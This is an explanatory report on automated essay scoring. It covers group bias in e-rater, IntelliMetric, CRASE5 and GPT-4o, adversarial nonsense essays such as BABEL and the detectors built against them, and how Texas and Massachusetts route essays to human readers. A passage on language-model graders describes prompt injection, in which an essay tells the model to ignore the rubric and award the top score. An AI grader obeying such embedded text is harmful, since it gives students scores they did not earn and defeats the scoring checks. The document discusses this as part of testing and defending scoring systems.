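ETS has published more on this subject than any other vendor. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, studied GRE essays by gender, ethnicity and country. A summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), gives the sample as about 3,000 issue essays and 3,000 argument essays. A companion evaluation used more than 750,000 essays on the same 252 prompts, so these figures are probably per prompt.

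On the issue essays, a human rater's score correlated more highly with e-rater's score than with a second human rater's in every gender and ethnic group. The average scores from e-rater and human raters were also close for most groups. Mainland China was the large exception, with an average of 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. On the argument essays, the gap for China was smaller, and African American test-takers averaged about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater.

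ETS researchers then looked for the causes, using essays from July 2009 to February 2010, with 1,000 responses to each of 215 prompts. These are some of their results for the issue essays. A positive gap means e-rater scored higher than the human raters.

| Group | Essays | Raters' average | e-rater's average | Gap (SMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
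| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

On the argument essays, the difference between e-rater's scores and those of human raters exceeded the limit for three groups. E-rater gave higher scores than the raters did to test-takers in China, and lower scores to African American test-takers and test-takers in Taiwan.

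### Why e-rater and the raters disagreed

Because ETS knows e-rater's features, the researchers could compare essays from China with everyone else's on each feature. The issue essays from China were longer than average and had more sophisticated vocabulary and a higher organization value, but they had more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics.

In a weighted sum, strengths can cancel out errors. In the worked e-rater example above, organization counts for 26% and the three error features together for 24%. An essay one standard deviation better than average on organization and one standard deviation worse on all three kinds of error would come out slightly ahead of an average essay. A human rater may instead decide, for example, that an essay with errors this serious can't get more than a 3, however well organized it is. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences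 Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, describe the raters' approach as conditional and rule-based, in contrast to e-rater's linear weighting.

The researchers also picked the essays on which e-rater and the raters disagreed most, and had five expert raters rescore 403 of them. They concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content. The leniency fits the earlier comparison in which e-rater missed most article errors in English learners' papers.

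Memorized passages are another possible cause. Bridgeman and colleagues noticed that the gap was much smaller for Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China, and suggested that coaching schools on the mainland teach students to memorize long passages of correct, generic text. Raters would recognize this text as partly off-topic, while e-rater would score it highly for grammar and structure. According to passages of the 2018 report quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, ETS trains its raters to treat such "shell text" neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it, but e-rater was not trained to do this and may have been overscoring the text.

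The evidence that memorization explains the gap is mixed. Bridgeman and colleagues thought memorized text would be harder to work into an argument essay, which would explain the smaller gap there. But the expert raters found shell text particularly common in the argument essays from China. Memorization probably contributed, though ETS has not shown how much.

The findings reached a wider public in August 2019, when Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, investigated machine scoring. It counted at least 21 states that used scoring engines on their tests, and in most of them people reread only a sample of the essays. It also reported that e-rater had raised Chinese students' scores by an average of 1.3 points and lowered African Americans' by 0.81. These figures are far larger than the gaps of 0.45 and 0.07 points in the table above, probably because they describe essays that ETS had picked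 for their large disagreements. ETS replied that the bias had harmed no students because a person also scored every essay. Bridgeman told the site that an adjustment to help one country's test-takers would probably hurt another's.

### What ETS changed

ETS considered averaging e-rater's score with one rater's, but because of the gap for China it chose the check-score arrangement, in which only human scores counted. The researchers set the permitted difference between rater and engine at half a point because, at that limit, no group's final scores differed noticeably from all-human scoring. The safeguard was costly because about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need a second reader. ETS also developed software to find text that closely matches another test-taker's.

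ETS later tested this safeguard, the check-score method, by deliberately biasing an e-rater model. According to *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, 5% to 8% more essays then went to another reader, and the final writing scores agreed with all-human scoring slightly better than before. With this method, a biased engine mainly means that the testing company pays for more readings.

That protection is weaker when the engine's score counts. If the GRE now averages the human and engine scores when they are close, as Inspira Advantage reports, an engine that scores a group 0.45 points too high could raise that group's average by up to about 0.2 points. The real effect would be smaller, because essays with the largest gaps go to a second human rater. The TOEFL has less protection, since an engine now does most of the scoring. The Hechinger Report, a news site that covers education,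 cites a 2012 study in which e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL essay scores for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. ETS has changed its engines since, so these gaps may have shrunk or grown. A university that relies on either test should ask for current results by country and first language.

### Matched groups on the GMAT

The GMAT's owner checked IntelliMetric in a different way after a British test-taker worried that it would penalize essays not written in American English. *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA* (Guo, 2009) drew on the records of 104,332 people. For each of six comparisons, Guo took a random sample of 300 members of a group and matched them with 300 similar people outside it. To do this, Guo used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the group, based on ten characteristics including the human essay score, verbal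 and quantitative scores, college grades and age, and paired people whose likelihoods were closest.

IntelliMetric's scores for the paired groups were about the same, as they should be if it treated the groups alike. Writers with English as a second language averaged 4.39 and the matched native speakers 4.37. The gaps were also 0.05 or less for speakers of other varieties of English, women, African Americans and Latinos. For Asian Americans, Guo reports a gap of 0.01, but the table shows averages of 5.1 and 5.0, and the significance test result fits a gap of about 0.1, which is still small on a scale of 0 to 6.

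However, Guo's design made a gap harder to find. Guo excluded essays on which the rater and IntelliMetric differed by more than a point, because a third reader had settled those scores, but unfair treatment would be easiest to see in those essays. Guo also put all second-language writers in one group. In ETS's data, the large gap for test-takers from mainland China would have shrunk considerably if the researchers had grouped them with those from India, Korea, Japan and Taiwan. And Guo assumed that the human scores were unbiased, so the study could not detect a bias that the raters shared with IntelliMetric.

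### CRASE5's two flagged groups

Wood and colleagues compared CRASE5's scores with Rater 1's by group. Only two gaps on the 1–6 scale exceeded the limit of 0.10, both on the second domain, development. They were 0.20 for Hispanic students and 0.14 for students of two or more races, and CRASE5 scored both groups higher than the rater did. The researchers call the differences between groups minimal.

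These two gaps deserve a closer look because they nearly disappear, to 0.05 and 0.06, when the comparison uses CRASE5's decimal predictions instead of its final scores. The cut points could cause this, but the averages that ACT published on the 2–12 scale suggest another explanation:

| Group | CRASE5's average, ideas and analysis | CRASE5's average, development |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.1 | 5.7 |
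| White | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Asian | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Hispanic | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Two or more races | 7.1 | 7.1 |

In every group except the two flagged ones, including men and women, the engine's average score for development is 0.4 or 0.5 below its average for ideas. In the two flagged groups, the engine's averages for development and ideas are identical, and so are the standard deviations. Their human scores are lower for development than for ideas, as in every other group. The most likely explanation is that someone mistakenly compared these groups' human development scores with the engine's ideas scores. If so, CRASE5 has no gap above the limit on the 1–6 scale. ACT could settle the question quickly by rerunning the two comparisons.

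### What small groups can show

The groups in the CRASE5 sample were small, so each SMD is uncertain. Because the engine and the rater scored the same essays, a rough standard error for the SMD is:

standard error = √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

Here r is the correlation between the engine's and the rater's scores within the group, and n is the number of essays. The true gap probably lies within two standard errors of the measured one. These are the results for ideas and analysis:

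| Group | Essays | r | Standard error | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 249 | .85 | .035 | .07 |
| Black | 346 | .83 | .031 | .06 |
| Asian | 583 | .83 | .024 | .05 |
| White | 1,878 | .80 | .015 | .03 |

A sample of 346 essays by Black students is enough to detect a large gap. If CRASE5's true gap were 0.20, the measured gap would almost always be over the limit of 0.10. But if the true gap were exactly 0.10, the measured gap would fall under the limit about half the time. The measured gap was 0.07, with CRASE5 scoring lower than the rater, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.13. ACT would need about 3,400 essays by Black students to reduce the margin of error to 0.02, and it can probably collect them because so many students take the test.

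CRASE5 was too harsh or too lenient overall on three of the 11 prompts, but the sample is too small to determine whether its scoring of any prompt was worse for one group. The 346 essays by Black students average about 31 per prompt, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

### Second-language writers and writers with disabilities

The CRASE5 comparison has no separate results for English learners or students with disabilities, who have more reason than most to worry about an engine that counts errors and gives higher scores to long, fluent writing.

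The ETS results show that a single average for second-language writers isn't enough. Burstein and Chodorow (1999) found that e-rater scored Chinese speakers higher than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, found 30 studies from 2000 to 2020 that compared engines and human raters on second-language writing. Most compared only overall scores.

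Their own study looked at specific qualities of writing in 192 essays by 48 English learners, who each wrote two TOEFL essays before a period of English study and two after it. The relation between e-rater's scores and raters' judgments of some qualities varied by task, and tended to be stronger after the course than before. The study had only 48 students, but it suggests that an engine's score may mean something slightly different before and after a course, which matters to a school that uses the scores to measure progress.

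There is less evidence on disability. *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues, 2016) compared human and automated scores for American test-takers with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The engine and the raters gave similar average scores in every group, even though the groups differed in essay length and spelling errors. This is reassuring for the GRE, but graduate school applicants have already succeeded in college, and a seventh grader with dyslexia may write very differently from them.

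### Language-model graders

In 2024, two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, tested GPT-4o, then one of the newest models behind ChatGPT, on 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report described the unpublished results. GPT-4o and the human raters used the same six-point scoring guide and had no information about the students' race. GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. It scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower, with an average of 3.2 instead of 4.3.

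The researchers don't know why GPT-4o deducted more points from Asian American students' essays than from other students'. It may have compressed the top of the scale, since it gave only three 6s and the raters gave 732. That would lower Asian American students' scores the most, because they had the highest average. But it should also lower scores less for groups that raters scored below white students, and the deductions for white, Black and Hispanic students were about the same. A better test is to compare essays that got the same score from raters. If GPT-4o deducts more from Asian American students' 4s than from other students' 4s, compression at the top of the scale isn't the whole explanation. This comparison should adjust for random error in the raters' scores, because a 4 by a student from a higher-scoring group is slightly more likely to be an essay that deserved a 5.

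Results for one scoring engine don't carry over to another. E-rater scored some Asian test-takers higher than human raters did. So did a grader from a 2021 competition, built on an earlier language model called BERT, when it scored Asian Americans' answers on a reading test. GPT-4o scored Asian test-takers lower than raters did, but Johnson and Zhang gave it no sample essays, and including some might have changed the result. Schools in 2026 use newer models, and any school that adopts one needs its own comparison of machine and human scores across groups.

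Rewriting essays gives more direct evidence on second-language writers because only the wording changes. In the LLaMA and Qwen experiment described earlier, non-native phrasing alone lowered the average score from both models, though a human rater might have taken off points too.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

A list of features and weights turns the search for a cause into arithmetic. When an engine's score is a weighted sum, as e-rater's was, multiplying a group's average on each standardized feature by that feature's weight shows how much the feature raises or lowers the group's score. Suppose, with invented figures and the weights from the worked example, that a group is 0.6 standard deviations above average on organization and 0.8 below average on grammar, usage and mechanics:

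- organization adds 0.6 × 26%, or 0.156
- the three error features subtract 0.8 × 24%, or 0.192

The organization feature offsets most of the penalty for errors. If raters place the group far below average, a researcher knows to examine organization first. The vendor can then have raters check whether essays with high organization values are well organized or just long. For a model without fixed weights, such as CRASE5's, the vendor can still change one feature at a time and measure how much the group's average changes.

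An outsider who knows only that CRASE5 has a gap for some group can't begin to find the cause, because ACT hasn't published the system's 39 features. Johnson and Zhang had the essays, the scores and the students' backgrounds, but they could only guess at the cause of the gap in GPT-4o's scores, and they called the model a "huge black box".

How to fix a score gap between groups depends on its cause. If the engine gives too much weight to length, the vendor can reduce that weight for everyone. If nobody knows the cause, the obvious way to remove the gap is to add or subtract points by group, but then two people who wrote the same essay would get different scores because of where they came from.

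## Testing the engine with nonsense essays

When students write in earnest, essays with high counts of the features an engine measures usually also make sense. An engine that responded to meaning and one that responded only to the counts would therefore give these essays similar scores, and a buyer could not tell the two apart by their agreement with raters. Nonsense essays with high counts would reveal the difference, but students rarely write them, and validation studies may exclude the nearest examples, as ACT did when it left essays with condition codes out of its CRASE5 sample. Researchers therefore have to produce them on purpose.

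### People who tried to fool e-rater

ETS ran an early test of this kind on its own engine, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, 27 people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. Two trained readers then scored the 63 essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

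| Writer's aim | Essays | e-rater erred in the intended direction | By a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 30 | 26 (87%) | 20 |
| Score too low | 24 | 10 (42%) | 6 |

The writers made no prediction for the other nine essays. The last column is the better measure of success, because a half-point gap appears whenever the two readers differ by a point and e-rater matches one of them. By that measure, two-thirds of the attempts to get too high a score worked, as did a quarter of the attempts to get too low a score.

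The largest gaps between e-rater's scores and human scores came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. E-rater also overrated essays that rambled or reasoned badly but used relevant words and complex sentences. It underrated some essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions, according to the annotated bibliography in NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*.

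Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail to evaluate essays accurately if used alone to score a high-stakes test. According to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), ETS later added flags that send essays with this kind of repetition directly to human raters, without an e-rater score. The original study was small, and its writers knew far more about the engine than most test-takers would, so a defender could reasonably say that students could not fool an engine the way experts can.

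### BABEL

Les Perelman tried to answer that defense by fooling the engines with a program less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL). The user enters one to three keywords, and the program produces an essay of mostly grammatical sentences filled with long, rare words. One essay includes the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life."

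The team based BABEL's design largely on the e-rater features that Attali and Burstein had published, and finished it in four weekly meetings. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that BABEL essays got high scores from all four engines the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, an MIT engine called EASE, and MY Access!, the classroom product that uses IntelliMetric. Pearson had refused to let him test its engine.

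The fullest results are for e-rater and come from ETS's paid GRE practice site. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists 38 scores on a scale of 1 to 6: 16 sixes, 18 fives and four fours. The site refused to score one other essay, warning that it was too long at 1,071 words.

Perelman also lists the number of words in each essay. Since none of the essays makes sense, they show how e-rater's scores varied with length when there was no meaning to reward:

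| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 words | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 words or more | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The site's standard comments for top scores praised the writer for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

The published evidence on IntelliMetric is much more limited. The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reports that MY Access! gave one BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning". Perelman writes that BABEL essays consistently did well on IntelliMetric, but his page gives individual scores only for e-rater.

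In August 2019 Motherboard repeated the experiment on ETS's practice site with two BABEL essays, and both got 4 out of 6. Two essays are too few to show whether e-rater had become stricter.

### ETS's answer

ETS had published a response the year before. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays from the key terms of 100 real prompts. The prompts came from a graduate admission test, a test for future teachers and a test of English proficiency.

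Their results confirmed Perelman's. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and raised no advisory, ETS's term for a warning flag, on any of them. That year, ETS researchers wrote in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection that they had changed or removed most of the mechanisms that let people fool an early version. The 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave some BABEL essays lower scores, but Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that those scores were still much too high.

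Their explanation is that e-rater adds up weighted feature values without checking whether the values are normal for a human writer. Every BABEL essay had a higher value for vocabulary sophistication than every student essay. These high values raise the score, but they also make BABEL essays easy to detect.

The researchers therefore trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to distinguish BABEL essays from student essays. The classifier combines many decision trees and labels each essay according to the majority of their predictions. The training set contained 165,070 essays, a little under half of them by students, chosen so that their e-rater scores were similar to BABEL's. The classifier then labeled 41,260 other essays without error.

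To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real tests. The abstract reports 76 flagged essays, but the table adds up to 90, because 76 is the figure for one of the five writing tasks. Even at 90, the classifier flagged only about one essay in 4,800. Raters had marked 58 of the 90 as unscorable, given 31 a score of 1, and given one a score of 2, so the flag put hardly any competent writers at risk.

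However, 88 of the 90 flags came from the English proficiency test, which supplied 65% of the essays. The one flagged essay the paper prints is full of misspellings and refers to the "perusing" section of the test, apparently meaning the reading section. Someone may have replaced ordinary words with synonyms, in which case the flag detected a different trick.

The perfect result applies only to essays from BABEL. Cahill and colleagues say that an essay mixing nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, how closely related an essay's words are on average. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive student essays. On the fifth, which asked for a summary of two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

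ETS applied for a patent on the method by Cahill and colleagues in July 2019 and received it in December 2023. The patent covers developing a classifier from the feature values of nonsensical and good-faith essays, but it doesn't show which tests use one. The 2018 paper said that ETS was building the flag into e-rater and that a practice site without raters could report a score of 0 for a flagged essay. A year later, Motherboard's two nonsense essays each scored 4 on the practice site, so either the site did not have the flag yet or the flag missed both essays.

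ETS's other defense is that practice sites differ from real tests, on which a person also reads the essay. A person would almost certainly give a BABEL essay a very low score. On the GRE, ETS typically discards e-rater's score when it is far from the human rater's, so a 6 like those from the practice site would not count. On tests that only an engine scores, an automatic check has to detect the nonsense.

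### Perelman's reply

Perelman calls the BABEL flag "a solution in search of a problem", because no student could run the generator during an exam. He built the generator to expose a weakness in the engines, and he thinks the flag mainly helps ETS's public relations. He sees the real danger as students who memorize rare words and pad their essays. He cites a batch of Brooklyn College placement essays that used the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers noticed the pattern, and he argues that an engine would have rewarded it.

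Perelman is right that detecting BABEL's output doesn't make the scoring model respond to meaning. By his reading of the 2018 charts, the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the BABEL essays on the teachers' test and to nearly all of those on the two-source task. Cahill and colleagues partly agree, saying that developing features for qualities such as semantic cohesion is perhaps more important than countering each new trick.

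The evidence for the danger Perelman describes is weaker. A 2014 ETS study replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the e-rater scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A coached student could change more, but nobody in this exchange measured how much the student would gain.

### The two errors a filter can make

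The BABEL flag is one of many filters that automatically check for responses an engine should not score normally. Perelman lists ETS advisories for essays that are off-topic, too short, too long, too repetitive, copied from the prompt, or organized in a way the program cannot analyze. Pearson's engine checks for statistical outliers, and the company can make these checks stricter for high-stakes tests.

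A filter that catches more nonsense essays usually also flags more honest essays that are merely unusual. In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 essays, 100 are nonsense, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest essays. It flags 1,089 essays, of which 999 are honest. If the vendor relaxes the filter so that it flags only 0.1% of honest essays, the false alarms fall to about 100, but the filter might catch only 60 of the nonsense essays, and the other 40 would get ordinary scores. If raters read the flagged essays, a false alarm only takes up their time, but if the system automatically gives those essays a 0, it penalizes honest students.

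The students most at risk of being wrongly flagged are those who write in ways the developers did not expect. A repetition filter could flag a student who uses a refrain, and NCTE lists effective repetition among the qualities of good writing that computers cannot recognize. A filter that looks for the prompt's vocabulary could flag a student who answers with a story.

Good writing can also pass the filters and still get a low score. Perelman cites a report that Mark Shermis, who ran the 2012 contest, submitted Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address to several early engines and that it received only 2s and 3s.

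Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, tested e-rater's flags and found that some worked more consistently than others. A buyer should therefore ask how often each flag misses essays it should catch and how often it marks essays it shouldn't, with the false alarms reported for each group of students.

### Neural and language-model graders

Early neural engines often missed nonsense that a list of counts would also miss, even though they learn their own features. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, found that changing as much as a quarter of an essay with unrelated content did not lower its score. This test is closer than BABEL to what a student could do, because most of the essay is still honestly written.

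*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) gives a reason for such results. The models it examined treated an essay as a "bag-of-words", responding to the words present rather than to how they formed an argument. Large changes in content barely affected the score (overstability), while some small changes affected it too much (oversensitivity).

Language models can do much more with meaning than older scoring engines, but a grader built on one can still reward nonsense. In a shared task, several teams built language-model systems to evaluate answers to questions about a text. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports that nonsensical questions or answers fooled these evaluators very easily. The evaluators also gave fairly high scores when the organizers shuffled the answers, so that each one was on the right topic but answered a different question.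 These systems were not essay graders, and some used small models such as GPT-4.1-nano, which newer models have long surpassed. The results therefore don't establish whether a particular school's grader has the same weakness.

Language-model graders also have a weakness that feature-counting engines don't. They receive both the essay and the scoring instructions as text, so a student can write a sentence telling the model to ignore the rubric and award the top score, which is known as prompt injection. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) says that these graders' reactions to atypical responses had not been well studied. It recommends training the model on such responses with the scores they deserve, then testing it again and documenting the results. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* tests a language-model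 system on meaningless text, among other irrelevant factors, and a buyer can ask any vendor for the same test.

Chatbots have also made BABEL a less realistic threat. In 2018 even untrained readers could easily recognize a machine-generated essay, according to *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023). Current chatbots write essays that make sense, so a classifier trained on BABEL's strange vocabulary is unlikely to flag them.

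### From nonsense to ordinary essays

The BABEL results show that an essay did not need to make sense to get a top score from the version of e-rater on the practice site. They do not show that e-rater ranks ordinary students badly, because its agreement with human raters on earnest essays is the same as it was before anyone built BABEL.

That defense holds only while students keep writing like those whose essays trained the engine, which coaching can change.

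The results also matter for students who have never heard of BABEL. If e-rater can give a 6 to an essay with no argument, it can also give the same score to two honest essays with similar counts when one argues well and the other badly. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need ordinary essays instead of nonsense ones. They would have to collect pairs that match on the engine's features, have raters judge the arguments, and compare the scores.

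## Deciding which essays a person must read

A trained rater would give a BABEL essay a very low score, but may never see it. Every testing program that uses a scoring engine has to decide which essays people read.

### Four ways to share the reading

One cautious choice is to have a person score every essay and use the engine as the second rater, as ACT does on its International, state and district tests. The engine's score counts toward the final score, so part of any bias in it carries over. Under the check-score method that ETS chose for the GRE, the engine's score is used only to decide whether a second person reads the essay.

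In cheaper arrangements, the engine alone scores most essays. People may read a random sample, which shows the testing company how well the engine is doing but does little for students outside the sample. With confidence routing, the company instead has people read the essays the engine is most likely to have scored wrongly.

| Arrangement | Example | Human readings per 100 essays | Errors that reach students |
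|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | ACT before late 2022 | 200, plus third readings | Errors both raters make |
| One person and the engine, both counting | ACT state and district tests | 100, plus extra readings | Part of any engine bias |
| One person, with the engine as a check | GRE, in ETS's study | 141 to 147 | Errors the person and the engine share |
| Engine, with a random sample for people | Massachusetts, 2025 | about 10 | Engine errors outside the sample |
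| Engine, with doubtful essays for people | Texas, 2024 | about 58 | Engine errors with a high confidence estimate |

The Texas figure is high because people read only 29 of every 100 essays, but two people read each one.

### How Texas does it

Since December 2023, a scoring engine supplied by Cambium Assessment has given the first score to written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the tests that Texas schoolchildren take each year. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people then rescore at least 25% of answers, and their scores replace the engine's. People score all answers in Spanish.

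Before adopting the engine, the agency ran a proof-of-concept study on answers from spring 2023 that people had already scored, as it told districts in *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024). *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional center that supports Texas schools, reports that the study covered five groups of students and that the engine met the agency's criteria.

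The fullest figures are in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers 9.69 million written answers on the reading tests, including 3.2 million essays. The report documents Cambium's own procedures, so it is partly a vendor's account of its own engine. People scored 28.2% of the answers, which reached them in one of three ways:

- **Random selection (9.6%).** These scores are used to monitor the engine and refit it to that year's answers.
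- **Warning codes (2.3%).** The engine flags answers with unfamiliar vocabulary or an unusual score.
- **Low confidence (16.4%).** The engine's estimate of its own accuracy was low.

The engine scored the other 71.8%. (The report's introduction gives 72.2%, which would make the total more than 100%.)

Expert raters read about 65,000 answers that a warning code had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary and gave nearly all of them a 0, so the agency is considering letting the engine score such answers without human review. Raters' scores varied much more for answers flagged because the engine's score was unusual, for example when two of its models differed by more than a point. On the sixth-grade essay, raters gave 48% of these answers a 0 for ideas and 14% a 5 or a 6.

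The agency made the change mainly to save money. It estimates that having people score everything would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The actual saving may be smaller. The Austin Chronicle reported in May 2026 that the agency put its net saving from 2023 to 2024 at about $9.8 million, with the number of scorers falling by nearly 10,000 from about 15,000. In April 2024, an agency official had told The Texas Tribune that the number would fall from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. The counts differ, but both imply a cut of about two-thirds.

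Having a person read an answer would cost roughly $2 to $3, which is the $15 million to $20 million divided by the roughly 7 million answers that the engine scored alone. This is an upper limit because the estimate also covers other subjects. Sending another 10% of the reading answers to people would therefore cost no more than about $3 million a year.

### What a confidence estimate is

A confidence estimate is a prediction of whether the engine's score matches the score a person would give. It is based on how clearly the engine's output favors one score over the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine gives these probabilities for two essays on a scale of 0 to 3:

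| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 2% | 8% | 85% | 5% |
| Essay B | 5% | 45% | 42% | 8% |

Essay A gets a 2 and essay B gets a 1, but B could almost as easily have been a 2. These probabilities are not reliable enough to use directly, so Cambium fits a second model to essays that people have scored, marking each one 1 if the engine matched the person and 0 if it didn't. The model is a probit regression, which in its simplest form would be:

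chance of a match = Φ(a + b × highest probability)

Φ converts any number into a probability using the normal curve. If a is −0.5 and b is 2, the chance of a match is Φ(1.2) = 88% for essay A and Φ(0.4) = 66% for essay B. Cambium's version uses several properties of the engine's output instead of one.

The last step ranks the essays by confidence and sends the lowest 10% to people. Texas scored every answer twice, first with a model fitted to earlier tests and then with one refitted to that spring's answers. An answer went to a person if either model ranked it in its lowest 10%, so people received 16% of the answers instead of 10%.

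A cutoff based on rank, such as the bottom 10%, fixes the share of essays people read. If the engine did worse on next year's prompt, people would still read only 10%, and more errors would get through. A cutoff based on the predicted chance of a match, such as sending people every essay below 75%, would give them more essays to read when the engine did worse.

### Does the estimate find the errors?

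Texas can answer this question because people also read a random sample. This table compares the engine's score for development of ideas, on a scale of 0 to 6, with the final human score:

| Grade | Same score, random sample | Same score, low confidence | Two or more points apart, random sample | Two or more points apart, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.9% | 49.9% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
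| 4 | 49.3% | 34.9% | 10.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 53.7% | 33.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% |
| 6 | 52.4% | 33.5% | 12.9% | 29.3% |
| 7 | 53.8% | 40.6% | 8.2% | 12.3% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 40.4% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| English I | 59.0% | 41.9% | 7.0% | 13.3% |
| English II | 49.8% | 32.9% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

The confidence estimate works in that the engine did worse on the low-confidence essays in every grade. These essays are also harder for people to score. On the short answers, two raters agreed with each other on 84.8% of the random sample and 78.9% of the low-confidence answers. The engine's agreement with people fell further, from 87.1% to 72.5%.

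The table also shows the weakness of a rank cutoff. The engine's scores matched human scores on 49.9% of the third-grade essays it scored with the least confidence, and on 49.3% of all fourth-grade essays. A typical fourth-grade essay, which probably went unread, was therefore about as likely to have a questionable score as a third-grade essay that the system sent to a person.

The number of errors the routing catches can be estimated roughly from the published figures. Excluding the random sample and the essays with warning codes, about 21% of essays went to people because of low confidence. These contained a little over a quarter of all mismatches and nearly 40% of the gaps of two points or more. Of the essays the engine scored alone, about 8%, or roughly 150,000, have an ideas score at least two points from the one people would have given. Some of those gaps are the raters' errors, and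 two other people might also differ by two points on many of the same essays. The agency doesn't know how often they would, because it doesn't have separate pairs of raters score the same essay.

Vendors can also have little data for fitting the confidence model. Cambium had only 376 essays for English II. The human scores that arrived in time for refitting came mostly from answers on which two raters had agreed, so the models were refitted on too few of the hard cases that the confidence estimate is supposed to find.

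ACT has the same problem in National testing, where CRASE now scores selected essays alone. In the January 2026 study, CRASE5's scores for ideas and analysis differed from Rater 1's on 28.9% of essays. If ACT sent a fifth of essays to people and its routing caught errors as well as Texas's did, the engine's scores would still differ from a rater's on about 26% of the essays it scored alone, nearly all by one point. Reviewers of ACT's validity argument for the confidence scores should look for agreement with human raters above the cutoff, reported for each prompt, because the engine scores those essays alone. ACT can keep measuring that agreement only if people continue to read some of those essays.

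### What a random sample can miss: Massachusetts

In 2025, an automated engine gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school tests. People were supposed to check 10% of the engine-scored essays. A teacher found the problem by comparing students' essays with their scores. One essay that had received a 0 deserved 6 points out of 7.

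If the 1,400 essays had been spread evenly, the check would have included about 140 of them, and the chance of it including none would be almost zero. Either the essays were not spread evenly, or people gave some of them very different scores from the engine's and nobody acted on the difference.

A random sample can easily miss errors when a fault affects one batch. If the testing company draws its sample early and the fault comes later, people never see the affected essays. The state blamed a temporary technical problem, which would fit this explanation.

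Averages could have hidden the errors even if people had read 140 of the misscored essays. Suppose that people and the engine ordinarily differed by two or more points on about 10% of essays, as in Texas. A sample of 75,000 essays would then contain about 7,500 such gaps. Another 140 would raise the rate to about 10.2%, too small a change for anyone watching a daily agreement figure to notice.

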